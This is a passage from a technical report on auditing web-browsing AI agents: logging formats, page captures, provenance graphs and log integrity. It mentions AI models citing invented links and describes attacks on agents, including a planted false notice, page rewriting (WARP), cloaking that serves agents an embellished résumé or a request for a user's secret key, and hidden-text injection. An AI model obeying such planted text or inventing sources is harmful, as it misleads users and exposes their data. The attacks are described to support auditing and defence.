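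The argument for withholding what competitors could train on is strongest for the agent's reasoning, which shows why it chose one page over another. The queries and addresses also have some training value, since a competitor could fetch the same pages and reconstruct much of the run. But all three providers already disclose search queries, and Anthropic also returns the searches and fetches in order. A provider that accepts this risk for developers who pay for its interface would need another reason to refuse a list of opened pages to the person who asked the question.

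### Untidy records on the provider's servers

When search runs on the provider's machines, filtering and splitting a run among components may leave no single file that corresponds to a navigation log. Providers openly describe these arrangements as ways to save work and tokens. Observers, not providers, claim that the arrangements make disclosure difficult.

OpenAI lets developers choose a low, medium or high amount of search context, but warns that the setting doesn't fix an exact number of tokens or the number of sources. Developers therefore can't tell from the setting how much of a page, such as a ferry timetable, reached the model. To show that, the provider would have to store the condensed text the model read as well as the page.

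It is much less convincing for searches, because providers count them to charge for them. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches and doesn't bill for those that fail, so its systems have to tell the two apart. Google charges for each query that a Gemini 3 model sends to its search engine. In its example, a request to describe Albert Einstein's life leads to three billable queries. Anthropic doesn't charge separately for page fetches but still reports how many there were.

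Filtering doesn't have to break the sequence either. When a program runs a search for Claude, Anthropic labels the search with the program call that made it. The same kind of label could show which sub-agent opened a page.

### Crowded screens

One possible reason for withholding the full log of pages an agent visited is that most people who ask about something like a ferry don't want to read it. OpenAI comes closest to stating this reason. It describes inline citations as showing only the most relevant references and offers developers the complete list separately, but it doesn't present this as a reason to keep the list from users.

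The amount of material depends on whether the provider shows a list of pages or their full text. On average, the reports that Singha Roy and colleagues collected cited about 8 pages each for GPT-5.6 Luna and 22 for Claude Sonnet 5. Even if the agents retrieved several times as many pages, these would fit in a list that opens with a click. The full text of the cited pages is much longer, at about 117,000 tokens for a Luna report and 324,000 for a Sonnet 5 report, which is as much text as one or more novels.

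Clutter is a good reason to leave page text off the screen and to keep the list of addresses collapsed until the user opens it. But it doesn't justify discarding the list when the run ends, because a saved file takes up no screen space.

### Security

Anthropic has given security reasons for restricting which addresses Claude can open, but not for hiding the addresses it did open. The security argument for hiding them is again an inference, and it takes two forms.

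The first reason concerns tampering. Anthropic rejects encrypted search results that someone has changed, so a developer can't insert false text and pass it off as a search result. This protection is sensible, but it doesn't require hiding the text. Anthropic could detect any change with a digital signature, a code computed from the text with a secret key, and leave the text readable.

The second reason is that a log might help attackers learn how to steer the agent. Whoever planted the false notice at P4, for example, would want to know whether agents read it. But if the agent loads the page live, the attacker can see the request in the website's own visitor records, and hiding the visit from the user withholds it from the person who might have noticed the attack. Providers have a better case for withholding the exact rules they use to detect malicious pages, since attackers could test their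 pages against those rules. An auditor does not need the rules to learn that the provider blocked a particular address.

### Privacy

Privacy is the reason providers state most clearly, but their statements are about storage. Google Cloud's *Web Grounding for Enterprise* describes a service for customers whose compliance rules forbid logging their data, and says that the service stores none of it. Ordinary grounding with Google Search keeps reliability logs for up to three days. Anthropic offers its basic search tool under zero data retention, an arrangement for customers who don't want the company to keep their data, and notes that the tool returns results in the response in real time.

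An agent's path can reveal a lot about the person who asked, which is a good reason to limit who else sees it. Even an address alone can be sensitive, because the part after the page name may contain search terms or an account identifier. Anthropic warns that website publishers may retain such details when Claude fetches a page. Before sharing a log with a stranger, a provider might have to remove these details or the whole address.

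None of this supports withholding the log from the person whose question produced it. A provider can disclose the log without keeping it, by sending it with the answer and then deleting its own copy. The developer then has to save the response when it arrives. A week after the ferry run, Google's three-day logs would be gone, and the developer's copy might be the only record of the route.

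## Formats for recording a browsing run

Most formats for agent records use one of three structures: a flat list of events, a tree of timed operations, or a provenance graph, in which typed links connect pages, actions and claims. A developer could record the run for the ferry question in any of them, but an auditor can answer different questions from each.

### A flat list

The simplest log has one line per event, in chronological order. This is the ferry run in JSON Lines, a common file format in which each line is a separate record with named fields. The page labels stand in for full addresses.

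```
{"id":"e1","time":"10:00:01","action":"search","query":"Northport ferry winter","returned":["P1","P2","P3"]}
{"id":"e2","time":"10:00:04","action":"open","address":"P3","status":"ok"}
{"id":"e3","time":"10:00:06","action":"open","address":"P4","status":"ok"}
{"id":"e4","time":"10:00:08","action":"open","address":"P1","status":"timeout"}
{"id":"e5","time":"10:00:38","action":"answer","cites":["P1","P4"]}
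```

An auditor can tell from this list what the agent requested and in what order. The last two lines show that the answer cites P1 although the request for it timed out. The list doesn't show where the agent found P4. The blog is the likely source because the agent had just opened it, but the address could also have come from the user's message. When several sub-agents work at once, neighbouring lines may be unrelated.

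Flat lists are easy to produce and share. *AgentSim* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović, 2026) released more than 103,000 steps by simulated search agents in this format. The fullest version contains each step's stated thought, action and result, along with the model's complete inputs and outputs. A shorter version lists only the agent's tool calls, with their inputs and outputs, and is close to a navigation log. But these agents searched fixed collections of documents, so they did not encounter pages that redirect, time out or change.

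### The fields an entry needs

On the live web, an entry needs enough detail to rule out several misreadings.

| Field | What can go wrong without it |
| --- | --- |
| Time of request and response | The auditor compares the answer with a version of the page from the wrong day |
| Parent event | Requests from different sub-agents run together into one false path |
| Requested address | An address that the model made up or altered leaves no sign |
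| Final address after redirects | The log names a page other than the one the agent received |
| Referring page and link text | Nobody can tell how the agent reached the page, or what the link promised |
| Response status | A failed request looks like a successful read |
| Content fingerprint | Nobody can tell whether a later copy has the same text |
| Portion passed to the model | The auditor assumes the model read text that the harness cut |
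| Model and harness versions | The auditor blames a changed page for a difference that a software update caused |

The parent event and the referring page are easy to confuse. The parent is the operation that started the request, such as a particular sub-agent's run, while the referring page is the page the address came from. For e3, the parent is the ferry agent's run and the referring page is P3.

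The status field should record more than the code the website sent. Some sites return a success code with a page that reads "not found" or asks the visitor to accept cookies, and WebGPT's harness and Anthropic's fetch tool add their own error messages. The field should therefore show whether the website or the harness refused the request, and whether any page text arrived.

A content fingerprint is a short code computed from the page's text, so it changes if the text changes. An auditor can use it to tell that two copies differ, but not to recover the page.

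With all of these fields, the entry for e3 might look like this:

```
id               e3
time             14 January, 10:00:06.4 to 10:00:07.0 UTC
parent event     ferry-agent run
requested        short link to P4
final address    P4
referring page   P3, opened at e2
link text        "latest service notice"
status           success, page text received
fingerprint      9f2c71...
passed to model  first 400 of 1,140 words
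versions         model of 5 January, harness 2.3
```

The blogger described an anonymous page as the latest service notice, which may be why the agent followed the link. The model read only about a third of the notice, so it would have missed any correction further down.

### Records made by the browser

If the agent works through an ordinary browser, existing tools can fill in many of these fields. An HTTP Archive (HAR) file is a log of network traffic that browsers' developer tools can export. It has an entry for each request, with the start time, duration, headers and status code, and can include the returned content. Each redirect has an entry with the next address, so an auditor can follow the chain from the requested page to the final one. The request headers often include the referring page's address, although websites and browsers can suppress or shorten it.

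A HAR file records in detail what the browser fetched, but little of what the agent did. Each image, script and advertisement on the travel blog gets its own entry, so opening P3 could add a hundred lines to the log. The file doesn't show which text the harness passed to the model or which sub-agent requested the page. HAR files can also contain cookies that give anyone who has them access to the user's accounts, so a developer has to remove these before sharing the file.

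Browser-automation tools, which let a program click and type in a browser, can record the missing actions. Playwright, a widely used one, can save a trace of each click, with snapshots of the page before and after it and the network requests that followed. An auditor could open the trace and see which link on the travel blog led to P4, along with the text around it.

Neither kind of file is much use for an agent that never opens a browser. Many research agents use a tool to fetch the text of a web page, so they have no clicks to record. If that tool runs on the provider's servers, the developer cannot capture its network traffic either.

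### A tree of timed operations

Software engineers have long had a similar problem with large websites, where one visit can set off work on dozens of machines. They follow it with a trace made of spans. A span records one operation, with its start and end times and the operation that called it. As spans, the ferry run forms a tree:

```
invoke_agent  ferry-agent            0.0 – 41.0 s
    chat                             0.0 –  1.5
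    execute_tool  search      (e1)   1.5 –  2.3
    chat                             2.3 –  4.0
    execute_tool  open P3     (e2)   4.0 –  4.9
    chat                             4.9 –  6.4
    execute_tool  open P4     (e3)   6.4 –  7.0
    chat                             7.0 –  8.5
    execute_tool  open P1     (e4)   8.5 – 38.5   error: timeout
    chat          answer      (e5)  38.5 – 41.0
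```

Each "chat" line is one call to the model. The tree shows that the agent spent 30 of its 41 seconds waiting for the ferry company's timetable and then answered without trying again. If the run had included sub-agents, each one's requests would appear under its own branch, so an auditor could tell which one opened the anonymous notice.

But the tree puts e2 and e3 side by side, even though the address requested in e3 came from the page fetched in e2. This is because a span's parent is whatever called it, and the agent made both calls. To find out which page led to which, the auditor still needs the referring page as a separate field.

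The operation names in the example come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common names for spans and their fields, so that one company's monitoring tool can read the records of another company's software. Its conventions for generative AI cover some of the table above well, with fields for the agent's version and the type of error, such as "timeout". They also record the model the developer requested separately from the model that responded, because a request for "gpt-4" may go to a dated version such as "gpt-4-0613".

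The conventions cover web pages in much less detail. In April 2026 they listed eight operations, including calling a model, invoking an agent, executing a tool and retrieving from a data source. None was for opening a page or following a link, and the additions that Greptime (2026), a database company, lists up to version 1.41 don't include one. A developer can record a page request as a tool call with the address among its inputs, but one developer may name that input "url" and another "link". The field "server.address" is also easy to misread, because in these conventions it means the address of the AI model's server, not the website's.

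OpenTelemetry's more general instrumentation can record web requests with their addresses and status codes. It works only where the developer's own software makes the request, so, like a HAR file, it misses pages that the provider fetches.

The conventions are also unfinished. They still had "Development" status in May 2026, and Greptime found changes to them in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37, for instance, renamed the field that identifies the provider. OpenTelemetry says existing tools should keep using the older version unless the developer opts in to the new one, so two well-maintained tools can record the same fact under different names. A log should therefore include the version of the conventions it follows.

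The project has since moved this work to a separate repository, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* states that the project no longer maintains the old pages. According to Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), an article for the software vendor TrueFoundry, the move took place in June 2026, and the new repository had no official release by 21 August.

Tools that use the same names may still record different content. The hosting company Cloudflare offers agent tracing that follows these conventions and works with several agent frameworks, including Think and Flue. Think doesn't store messages or tool inputs by default, while Flue stores both. With Think's defaults, the ferry agent's spans would show that it opened a page but not which page.

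Cloudflare may also truncate long inputs and results, and it keeps traces for only three or seven days, depending on the customer's plan. It recommends traces for debugging and says they are "not a complete or lossless record" of a conversation. These limits are reasonable for a tool that helps developers find slow operations, but they mean an external auditor can't treat a standard trace as an archive.

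### AgentTrace

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, February 2026) proposes a schema that combines a flat file with a tree of spans. (An unrelated system with the same name searches execution logs for the root causes of failures.) The schema sorts events into three groups, called surfaces. Operational events are calls to the agent's own functions. Cognitive events contain prompts, the model's replies and any reasoning it writes out. Contextual events are exchanges with outside systems, such as websites and databases.

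Each event has a unique identifier, a timestamp, the agent's name, its surface, and identifiers for the run and the operation it belongs to. The software that writes these records wraps itself around each public function of a Python agent. When the agent calls the function, the wrapper writes a "start" event, runs the original function, and then writes either a "complete" event with the duration or an "error" event. It therefore needs no changes to the agent's code. For e3, the result might look like this:

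```
cognitive     plan: check the notice linked from the blog
operational   start      open_page   summary of the input
contextual    web request to P4      status 200
operational   complete   open_page   0.6 s, summary of the result
```

This format records more than the list or the tree because it puts the model's stated plan next to the request. An auditor should treat the plan with some caution because, as Wang and colleagues point out, written reasoning is something the model produced, not an observation of the process that led to its output. The plan in the first line shows what the model wrote before opening P4, but it doesn't prove why the model opened it.

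Several of AgentTrace's design choices suit debugging better than auditing. It writes operational and cognitive events to JSON Lines files, but sends contextual events, which contain the web addresses, mainly to OpenTelemetry. Copying them to the file is optional. An auditor who receives only the files may therefore see the agent's plans and function calls but few of the pages it visited. The operational events contain summaries of inputs and results, which may or may not include the addresses.

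AlSayyad and colleagues also made sure that a logging failure never stops the agent. This is sensible for someone running a service, but it makes auditing harder because the agent can finish a run and give an answer with part of its log missing. A stricter harness could hold back each page from the model until it had saved the page's log entry, but it would fail more often.

The paper describes the design and says the overhead is low, with two events for a typical successful call, but it reports no timings or other measurements. It also does not test whether the records help anyone find a fault.

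### A provenance graph

To show that P3 led to P4, a record needs an explicit link between the page and the request. The usual starting point is PROV, a data model published in 2013 by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body. PROV has three kinds of node. An entity is a thing, such as a page's text or an answer. An activity is something that happens over time, such as a search. An agent is whoever is responsible for an activity, which can be a person, an organisation or software.

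A small set of relations connects entities, activities and agents. An activity "used" an entity, and an entity "wasGeneratedBy" an activity. One entity "wasDerivedFrom" another if it was made by transforming the other, as a summary is made from an article. An activity "wasAssociatedWith" an agent, and one agent "actedOnBehalfOf" another, as a sub-agent does for a lead agent.

Here X1 to X3 are the search extracts from P1 to P3, T3 and T4 are the texts of the two opened pages, and A is the answer:

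```
X1, X2, X3   wasGeneratedBy   e1
e2           used             X3    (address of the blog)
T3           wasGeneratedBy   e2
e3           used             T3    (link to the notice)
T4           wasGeneratedBy   e3
e4           used             X1    (address of the timetable)
e5           used             X1, X2, X3, T3, T4
A            wasGeneratedBy   e5
```

An auditor can use the graph to trace the answer back to the search. A came from e5, which had T4 as an input. T4 came from e3, which followed a link in T3, and T3 came from e2, which took its address from the search. With only the list or the tree, the auditor would have to guess this path. The graph also shows that e4 generated nothing, so the extract X1 was the only text from the ferry company that reached the answer.

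"Used" has a much weaker meaning in PROV than in this report. By PROV's definition, e5 used everything in the model's context when it wrote the answer, including the newspaper extract, whether or not any of it changed the answer. The graph would therefore be the same for run A, in which the model relied on P4, and run B, in which it answered from memory.

PROV also doesn't specify what a particular application should record. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, notes that it provides a way to express provenance but still needs requirements for each context and software that produces the links. Two developers could both describe the ferry run in valid PROV, one with a node for every paragraph and the other with a single node for the whole search.

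PROV-AGENT, which Souza and colleagues proposed in 2025, supplies some of the missing detail for AI agents. According to Wang and colleagues, it adapts PROV to prompts, model responses, decisions, tool interactions and the surrounding workflow. In the ferry run, the prompt that the model received after e3 and its response asking for P1 would each become an entity, so an auditor could see what the model had read when it decided to try the timetable. PROV-AGENT collects these links by adding recording code to the agent's framework while it runs, which again requires access to the harness.

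Wang and colleagues add two relations that PROV lacks, one for evidence that supports a claim and one for content that contradicts it. They also propose marking how each link came into the graph. A link is instrumented if the harness emitted it directly, as it can with "used" and "wasGeneratedBy". It is inferred if a person or a model added it afterwards, and declared if the agent itself reported it, as with a citation. Without these marks, a logged page request and someone's opinion about what the page proves would appear in the graph as the same kind of arrow.

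Recording a run in finer detail, down to single words, produces no new kind of link. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend logging each step and spending the rest of the budget on the ability to replay runs and on a consistent procedure for judging claims.

Agent traces contain what the software reported, but a reported command doesn't prove that the computer carried it out. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) therefore also monitors the operating system for new processes, changed files and network connections. It links a reported command to a process only if exactly one observed process fits, and marks the link as inferred. If more than one fits, it omits the link, because attributing an action to the wrong sub-agent can be worse than leaving it unattributed. Even a single match can be wrong if the system missed the true process, as the paper's tests showed.

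Making that second record can slow programs down considerably. In three test workloads on Linux, monitoring the system with the portable version of the tool made programs take a median of 62% to 409% longer, depending on the workload. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for websites might slow down less, but Wong and Chen did not measure browsing.

### Rebuilding links from an ordinary log

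Most existing logs don't link pages to requests, and nobody can add recording code to a finished run. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that reconstructs these links afterwards. It represents tool calls as activities and their inputs and outputs as entities, much as in PROV.

The first stage relies on exact matches. For every output, the program collects identifying strings such as file names, storage numbers and web addresses. It then looks for those strings in the inputs of later calls:

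link output *j* to call *i* if keys(*j*) ∩ references(*i*) ≠ ∅ and *j* < *i*

The program draws a link if the call mentions at least one string that identifies the earlier output. The condition on order prevents the program from linking a call to output that did not exist yet.

The second stage looks for looser evidence, such as a search term that appears in an earlier result. If the ferry agent had read P4 and then searched for "suspended until March", the shared words would suggest a link. AgentTrails stores these links as candidates, not facts. A language model then proposes changes to the draft graph, and the program accepts only those that refer to existing nodes, are consistent with the order of events and fit the schema. An auditor can still tell exact matches, candidates and the model's edits apart, and so can rely on the exact matches alone.

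For the ferry run, exact matching would connect the search to the requests for P3 and P1, since the search results contain both addresses. It would connect P3 to P4 only if the program also collected the links inside the blog's text. A redirect could still break that match, because the address on the blog might differ from the one in the log. The answer might not appear in the graph, since the graph's activities are tool calls and most agents don't submit their answers through a tool.

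Wu and colleagues demonstrated the prototype on two scientific tasks. In one, an agent calculated a frequency for a hypothetical hydrogen atom. The graph showed several physical constants feeding into one intermediate value, which fed two energy calculations and the final result. In the original log, those related calls were scattered among others.

The other demonstration compared runs of a genetics task. AgentTrails can merge several graphs by grouping calls with similar tools, inputs and outputs, and positions in the graph. Wu and colleagues merged the three best-scoring runs and found that the top one went directly from the data to the analysis, while the other two took detours. Merging could help an auditor see where several runs of the same question diverged.

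These examples illustrate the method but don't test its accuracy. Wu and colleagues marked 234 dependencies by hand in ten logs to score the program, but they describe the first results as "promising" and give no figures. They have not established how to weigh the different kinds of resemblance, or whether the method works on very long logs. They also did not try it on web browsing, which is probably harder than their examples. A storage number usually identifies one file, but the same link can appear in the menus and footers of dozens of pages the agent read, so exact matching would produce dozens of possible sources for one request.

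A rebuilt graph is a fair substitute when no better record exists. A harness can avoid having to rebuild the graph by recording the referring page when it makes each request, which adds one field per entry.

### One schema or several

These formats are hard to compare because they vary. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) observe in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that raw agent logs are unstructured text without a standard, while the tools that analyse failures need a standard representation. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and named the lack of a unified schema as a central open problem. They found that few schemas cover searches, tool calls, memory, messages between agents, claims and final answers together. None of the 25 benchmark entries in their catalogue captures all of these as well as the changes an agent makes to outside systems.

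Their review started from fifteen chosen works and followed citations, so it could have missed a suitable schema. But Solozobov searched four research databases and reached a similar result. He identified more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions and found none that covered the four layers he considered necessary, from the model's output to the rules that authorised the decision. The number of incompatible formats is a more useful finding than the perfect score of the schema he proposed, which means little because he chose the layers himself.

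Because browsing records vary in format, Singha Roy and colleagues had to define an opened page differently for each kind of record they compared. A shared schema could have required every system to record separately that it requested a page, that the page arrived, and that some of its text reached the model. The researchers could then have applied one definition to all the systems whose logs they could obtain.

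The main argument against a single schema is that people need records for different purposes. Wang and colleagues want a unified schema but accept that the right level of detail depends on the use. Links between claims and sources may be enough for a low-risk question-answering system, while an agent that can send money needs a record of where each input to each tool came from. A schema detailed enough for that agent would make the question-answering system use more storage and keep private data it doesn't need.

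Another objection is that it may be too early to set a standard. OpenTelemetry's repeated changes suggest that developers are still learning which records are practical. According to Greptime, one of those changes came about because recording each message as a separate event produced so many events in long conversations that developers found them painful to search. A standard fixed a year earlier might have locked in that mistake. A new proposal can also add to the variety it is meant to end. AlSayyad and colleagues call AgentTrace the first open standard for structured agent logging, but it is one more format for an analysis tool to support.

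These objections are strong against one schema for everything agents do, but weaker against a small shared core for browsing, where the actions are few and the web has had addresses, redirects and status codes for decades. The nine fields in the table would take up little space compared with the pages. Developers could add prompts, reasoning and links to claims as optional layers.

Developers can try this before OpenTelemetry finishes because, as Wong and Chen note, its spans can carry arbitrary extra fields. A group of developers could agree on names for the referring page, the final address and the portion passed to the model, and add these fields to the spans they already produce. A referring page can't be recovered later if the harness didn't record it, but a short program could convert the old logs if OpenTelemetry adopts different names.

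## Keeping the page as the agent saw it

The log entry for e3 contains P4's address, the time of the request and a fingerprint of the text, but not the notice itself. An auditor who opens the address a month later may find a new notice, an error message or a login form. To check what the agent read, the auditor needs a page capture, which is a copy of the page as the agent received it, stored with the time and address.

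### Why an address is not enough

Web pages often disappear. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 25% of web pages from 2013 to 2023 were no longer accessible, and a 2014 study that found over 70% of the links in the *Harvard Law Review* no longer led to the material originally cited.

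A page that still loads may have changed since the agent read it, and even a small edit can matter. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called WARP that rewrites about 13 words on a page that agents often retrieve, such as a forum thread. The altered page came up in 57% to 76% of research runs, and 38% to 51% of the reports cited it. If someone later restored the original words, a reader who followed the citation would see nothing wrong.

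Two visitors can also get different versions of a page at the same moment. The ferry company might choose which timetable to show based on the visitor's location, or show cancellations only to logged-in ticket holders. An agent running in a data centre abroad could then get a different timetable from the one shown to the person who asked the question.

### Pages that only agents see

Some websites deliberately send certain visitors a different page from the one everyone else gets. This is called cloaking, and website owners have long used it to deceive search engines. *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), from the security company SPLX, describes a test with five invented job candidates. Each had a résumé on a separate page, and SPLX's server sent AI agents an embellished version of one of them. Atlas gave that candidate 88 points out of 100 and ranked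 her first. When SPLX gave the same model the résumés that people would see, she got 26 points and came last.

The other four scores were identical in both rankings, so the altered résumé probably explains the difference. But SPLX reports only one ranking for each version, and it sells protection against such attacks.

*A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) demonstrated a more dangerous use. The test site showed people ordinary software documentation but showed agents a page asking for a secret key from the user's machine. The attack succeeded with all three models tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A user who opened the same address in a browser would not have found the request.

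These researchers built their own sites, so they showed that cloaking works but not how common it is. Websites can recognise agents. Fayolle (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, distinguished all six agents tested from people and from one another, and found that attempts to disguise an agent often made it easier to detect. On another test site, the classifier in *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) distinguished agents, crawlers and people with 100% accuracy.

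*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) gives the best count of a related problem, web pages with instructions planted for AI systems. It found 15,300 confirmed cases across 1.2 billion addresses, or about one in 78,000. The count is a poor guide to how common cloaking is, because a site that shows agents a different version of a page won't show that version to a crawler it doesn't recognise as an agent.

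When a site uses cloaking, an auditor who opens a cited link in a browser gets the version meant for people, not the one served to the agent. A capture made during the run preserves the agent's version. If the harness also loads the page in an ordinary browser at the same time, the auditor can compare the two. A difference doesn't prove deceit, because pages also vary with advertisements and the visitor's location.

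### What each kind of capture misses

A harness can save a page in several forms, and none of them is complete.

| Capture | What it contains | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw response | The code the website sent | Anything that scripts fetched later, unless the harness saves those responses too |
| Rendered page | The page's structure and text after its scripts ran | Text that the scripts removed or replaced |
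| Screenshot | What a person would have seen | Link addresses, text further down the page, and text in the code that the browser doesn't display |
| Accessibility tree | The headings, links, buttons and text that a browser passes to screen readers for blind users | The layout, most of what is in images, and anything the site hides from screen readers |
| Extracted text | The words the harness passed to the model | Whatever the harness cut |

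*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) includes a test page that looks like a neutral guide to supplements for type 2 diabetes, but its code contains an invisible claim that a product called GlucoBalance Pro is clinically proven to work. In one set of results for three models, hidden text like this usually had no effect, and its highest success rate was 18.2%. When it did succeed, a screenshot would not show an auditor the cause.

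The most useful pair of records to keep is the server's raw response and the version of the page the model received, such as extracted text, a screenshot or the accessibility tree.

In the ferry run, the harness cut P4 after 400 words. Suppose the live page now has a correction near the end, "sailings resume on 20 January". If the correction is in the raw response but not the extracted text, the harness cut it. If it is in neither, the site probably added it after the agent's visit. With only one of the two captures, the auditor could not tell which had happened.

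### WARC, WACZ and Memento

Archives have been copying web pages since the 1990s, and today they mostly store them in WARC files. A WARC file is a series of records. A request record contains what the browser or harness sent, and a response record contains what the website returned, including the status code. For e3, the response record would look roughly like this:

```
WARC-Type: response
WARC-Target-URI: (address of P4)
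WARC-Date: 2026-01-14T10:00:06Z
WARC-Payload-Digest: sha256:51be08...

HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: text/html

<html> ... the notice ... </html>
```

The digest is a fingerprint of the page's code, so it differs from the text fingerprint in the navigation log. WARC also has a record type for converted versions of a page, which suits the extracted text. Another type marks a page as unchanged since an earlier capture, so the archive doesn't have to store it twice.

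Finding one page in a large WARC file is slow without an index. Webrecorder, a project that develops web-archiving tools, announced a format called WACZ (Kreymer and Dickson, 2021). A WACZ package is a ZIP file that contains WARC files, an index and a list of pages. An auditor's software can look up P4 in the index and download only the part of the package that contains it.

The package also has a manifest listing the size and fingerprint of every file. Changing one word of P4 would change the fingerprint of the file that contains it. Since a forger could recalculate the fingerprints, Webrecorder has a separate specification for signing packages. A valid signature shows that the package hasn't changed since somebody signed it, but proving that the website sent the page requires other methods.

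WACZ would suit browsing runs well. Webrecorder allows extra fields in the list of pages and extra files in the package, so a developer could label P4's entry "e3" and include the navigation log. The specification is a draft without official standing, and it doesn't specify whose signature an auditor should trust. But the format is established enough that the Library of Congress describes it in *Web Archive Collection Zipped*, among the digital formats relevant to its collections.

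If nobody captured the page during the run, a public archive may have a copy. The Memento protocol, published in 2013, gives software a standard way to request one. The auditor's software sends P4's address and a date to a server called a TimeGate, which redirects it to the archived copy closest to that date. A second service, the TimeMap, lists all the copies with their dates. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, a large public collection, supports the protocol.

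Suppose the closest archived copy of P4 is from 9 January, five days before the run. If its text matches the fingerprint in the log, the auditor has recovered what the website sent. If the log has no fingerprint, the auditor can't rule out that the notice changed in those five days, or that the website sent the archive's crawler a different version than it sent the agent.

### Stale links and invented links

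Rao and colleagues used the Wayback Machine to separate stale links, which once led to a real page, from links that a model had invented. Their study, published in April 2026, covered about 23,000 addresses that ten systems had cited in answers to research questions. Two were deep research agents from Google and OpenAI, and the other eight were models with web search from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

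A program requested each address and searched the archive for those that failed. It counted a failed address as stale if the archive had any copy of it, and as invented if not. Refusals with status code 403 did not count as failures, because they usually come from working sites that block automated visitors.

| Systems | Failed | Classed as invented | Classed as stale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both deep research agents | 16.2% | 10.7% | 5.5% |
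| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Eight models with web search | 6.8% | 4.8% | 2.0% |

The 10.7% mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate of invented links than the eight search models combined, so the study doesn't show that deep research agents in general invent more links.

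Rao and colleagues' rates of invented links may not be lower bounds, as they claim, because counting a real page as invented when the Wayback Machine never saved it pushes the rates up. Four of the OpenAI search models had only about 18 to 35 failed links each, and none of those links had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues conclude that the models made up those addresses, but acknowledge that they can't confirm where the addresses came from without access to the retrieval process.

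The systems in that comparison are now several generations old, and newer ones appear to do better. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 94% to 100% of cited links worked. The researchers fetched the pages after the runs and did not distinguish invented links from links to pages that had disappeared or blocked their software.

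Amani and colleagues did make that distinction, using a similar archive test. They classed 0.2% of the links cited by GPT-5.3 as invented, compared with 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 0.1% for Grok 4.3. Some of the improvement comes from a narrower definition. Amani and colleagues counted a link as invented only if the website reported the page as missing, whereas Rao and colleagues also included timeouts and server errors.

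Their donated ChatGPT conversations include the search results, which reveal a larger problem with the archive test. The test classed 3,277 of ChatGPT's cited links as invented, but its own search tool had returned 3,190 of them, so the model hadn't made those up. Many were probably real pages that disappeared before the archive copied them.

### What a capture would settle

With the navigation log and the captures, an auditor can usually explain a dead link that has no archived copy.

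| What the auditor finds | Explanation |
| --- | --- |
| The address is in no message, search result or page from before the answer | The model recalled it from training or made it up |
| The address is in the search results, but the agent never opened it | The search tool supplied it, and the saved extract is all the model read |
| The request succeeded, and the capture contains the page | The page was real and has since disappeared |
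| The request failed during the run | The agent cited a page it could not open |

The first explanation holds only if the record is complete. If the harness failed to save a search result, a real address from it could look invented.

Captures also help when a page still exists but the auditor cannot open it. Rao and colleagues used a real browser to recheck 600 addresses that their link checker could not classify. They found that 11% were dead, 57% led to paywalls or other blocks, and the rest loaded normally. If the agent got past such a block, its capture may be the only copy the auditor can read.

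Agents can cite fewer dead links by checking each link before they answer. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for this, the share of failed links fell below 1%. But a link that works when the agent answers can still break or lead to different text the next day.

### Storage and copyright

Full capture takes up a lot of space. Suppose a service handles 10,000 runs a day, each run opens 50 pages, and an average page with its images and scripts is 2 MB:

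10,000 × 50 × 2 MB = 1,000,000 MB = 1 TB a day

A SHA-256 fingerprint, the kind in the WARC example, has 32 bytes:

10,000 × 50 × 32 bytes = 16 MB a day

Fingerprints therefore need about 1/60,000 of the space, but P4's fingerprint is useless if the author deletes the notice and no archive has a copy. A fingerprint of the raw code can also fail to match when the notice itself hasn't changed, because many pages include a new advertisement or the current time on every visit. A fingerprint of the extracted text avoids much of this problem if the auditor extracts the text in the same way.

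Saving the extracted text is a good compromise. Anthropic estimates that an average page is 2,500 tokens, which takes roughly 10 KB to store as text, or 5 GB a day for the whole service. The developer could also save raw responses for cited pages only, although that would leave out pages like the travel blog, which led the agent to P4.

Copyright and access terms are a more serious objection to keeping pages than storage is. A capture of the newspaper article copies the publisher's work, and whether the operator may keep it depends on the country, the purpose and any licence. A site's terms may also let a visitor read a page but not store it. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) argues that websites can't tell an agent acting for one person from a crawler collecting training data, so they block all automated visitors by default. An operator that stores every page its agents open would give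 publishers another reason to block them.

This objection applies more to publishing captures or reusing them for training than to keeping a private copy that the operator shows only to someone checking a particular answer, though even that may need permission. If the operator can't keep the page, it can still keep the fingerprint and perhaps the short passage the claim relies on.

The operator could also ask a public archive to save the page during the run, and let the archive handle the rights. But the archive would make its own request, so it might save the version of P4 meant for people even if the agent read a different one.

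## Whether the log can be believed

An auditor who receives the log of the ferry run has to check three properties separately. Integrity means nobody altered an entry after the harness wrote it. Completeness means the harness recorded every relevant event. Origin means a page in the log really came from the server named there. A log can have one property without the others. If the harness never recorded the failed request e4, the log would be incomplete even if the other four entries were unaltered. If it recorded an invented text for P4, that text would not have come from the named server, even if nobody altered the entry afterwards.

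### Chaining the entries

Software can protect integrity with hashes, which are fingerprints like those of the captured pages. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

h(i) = H(e(i), h(i−1))

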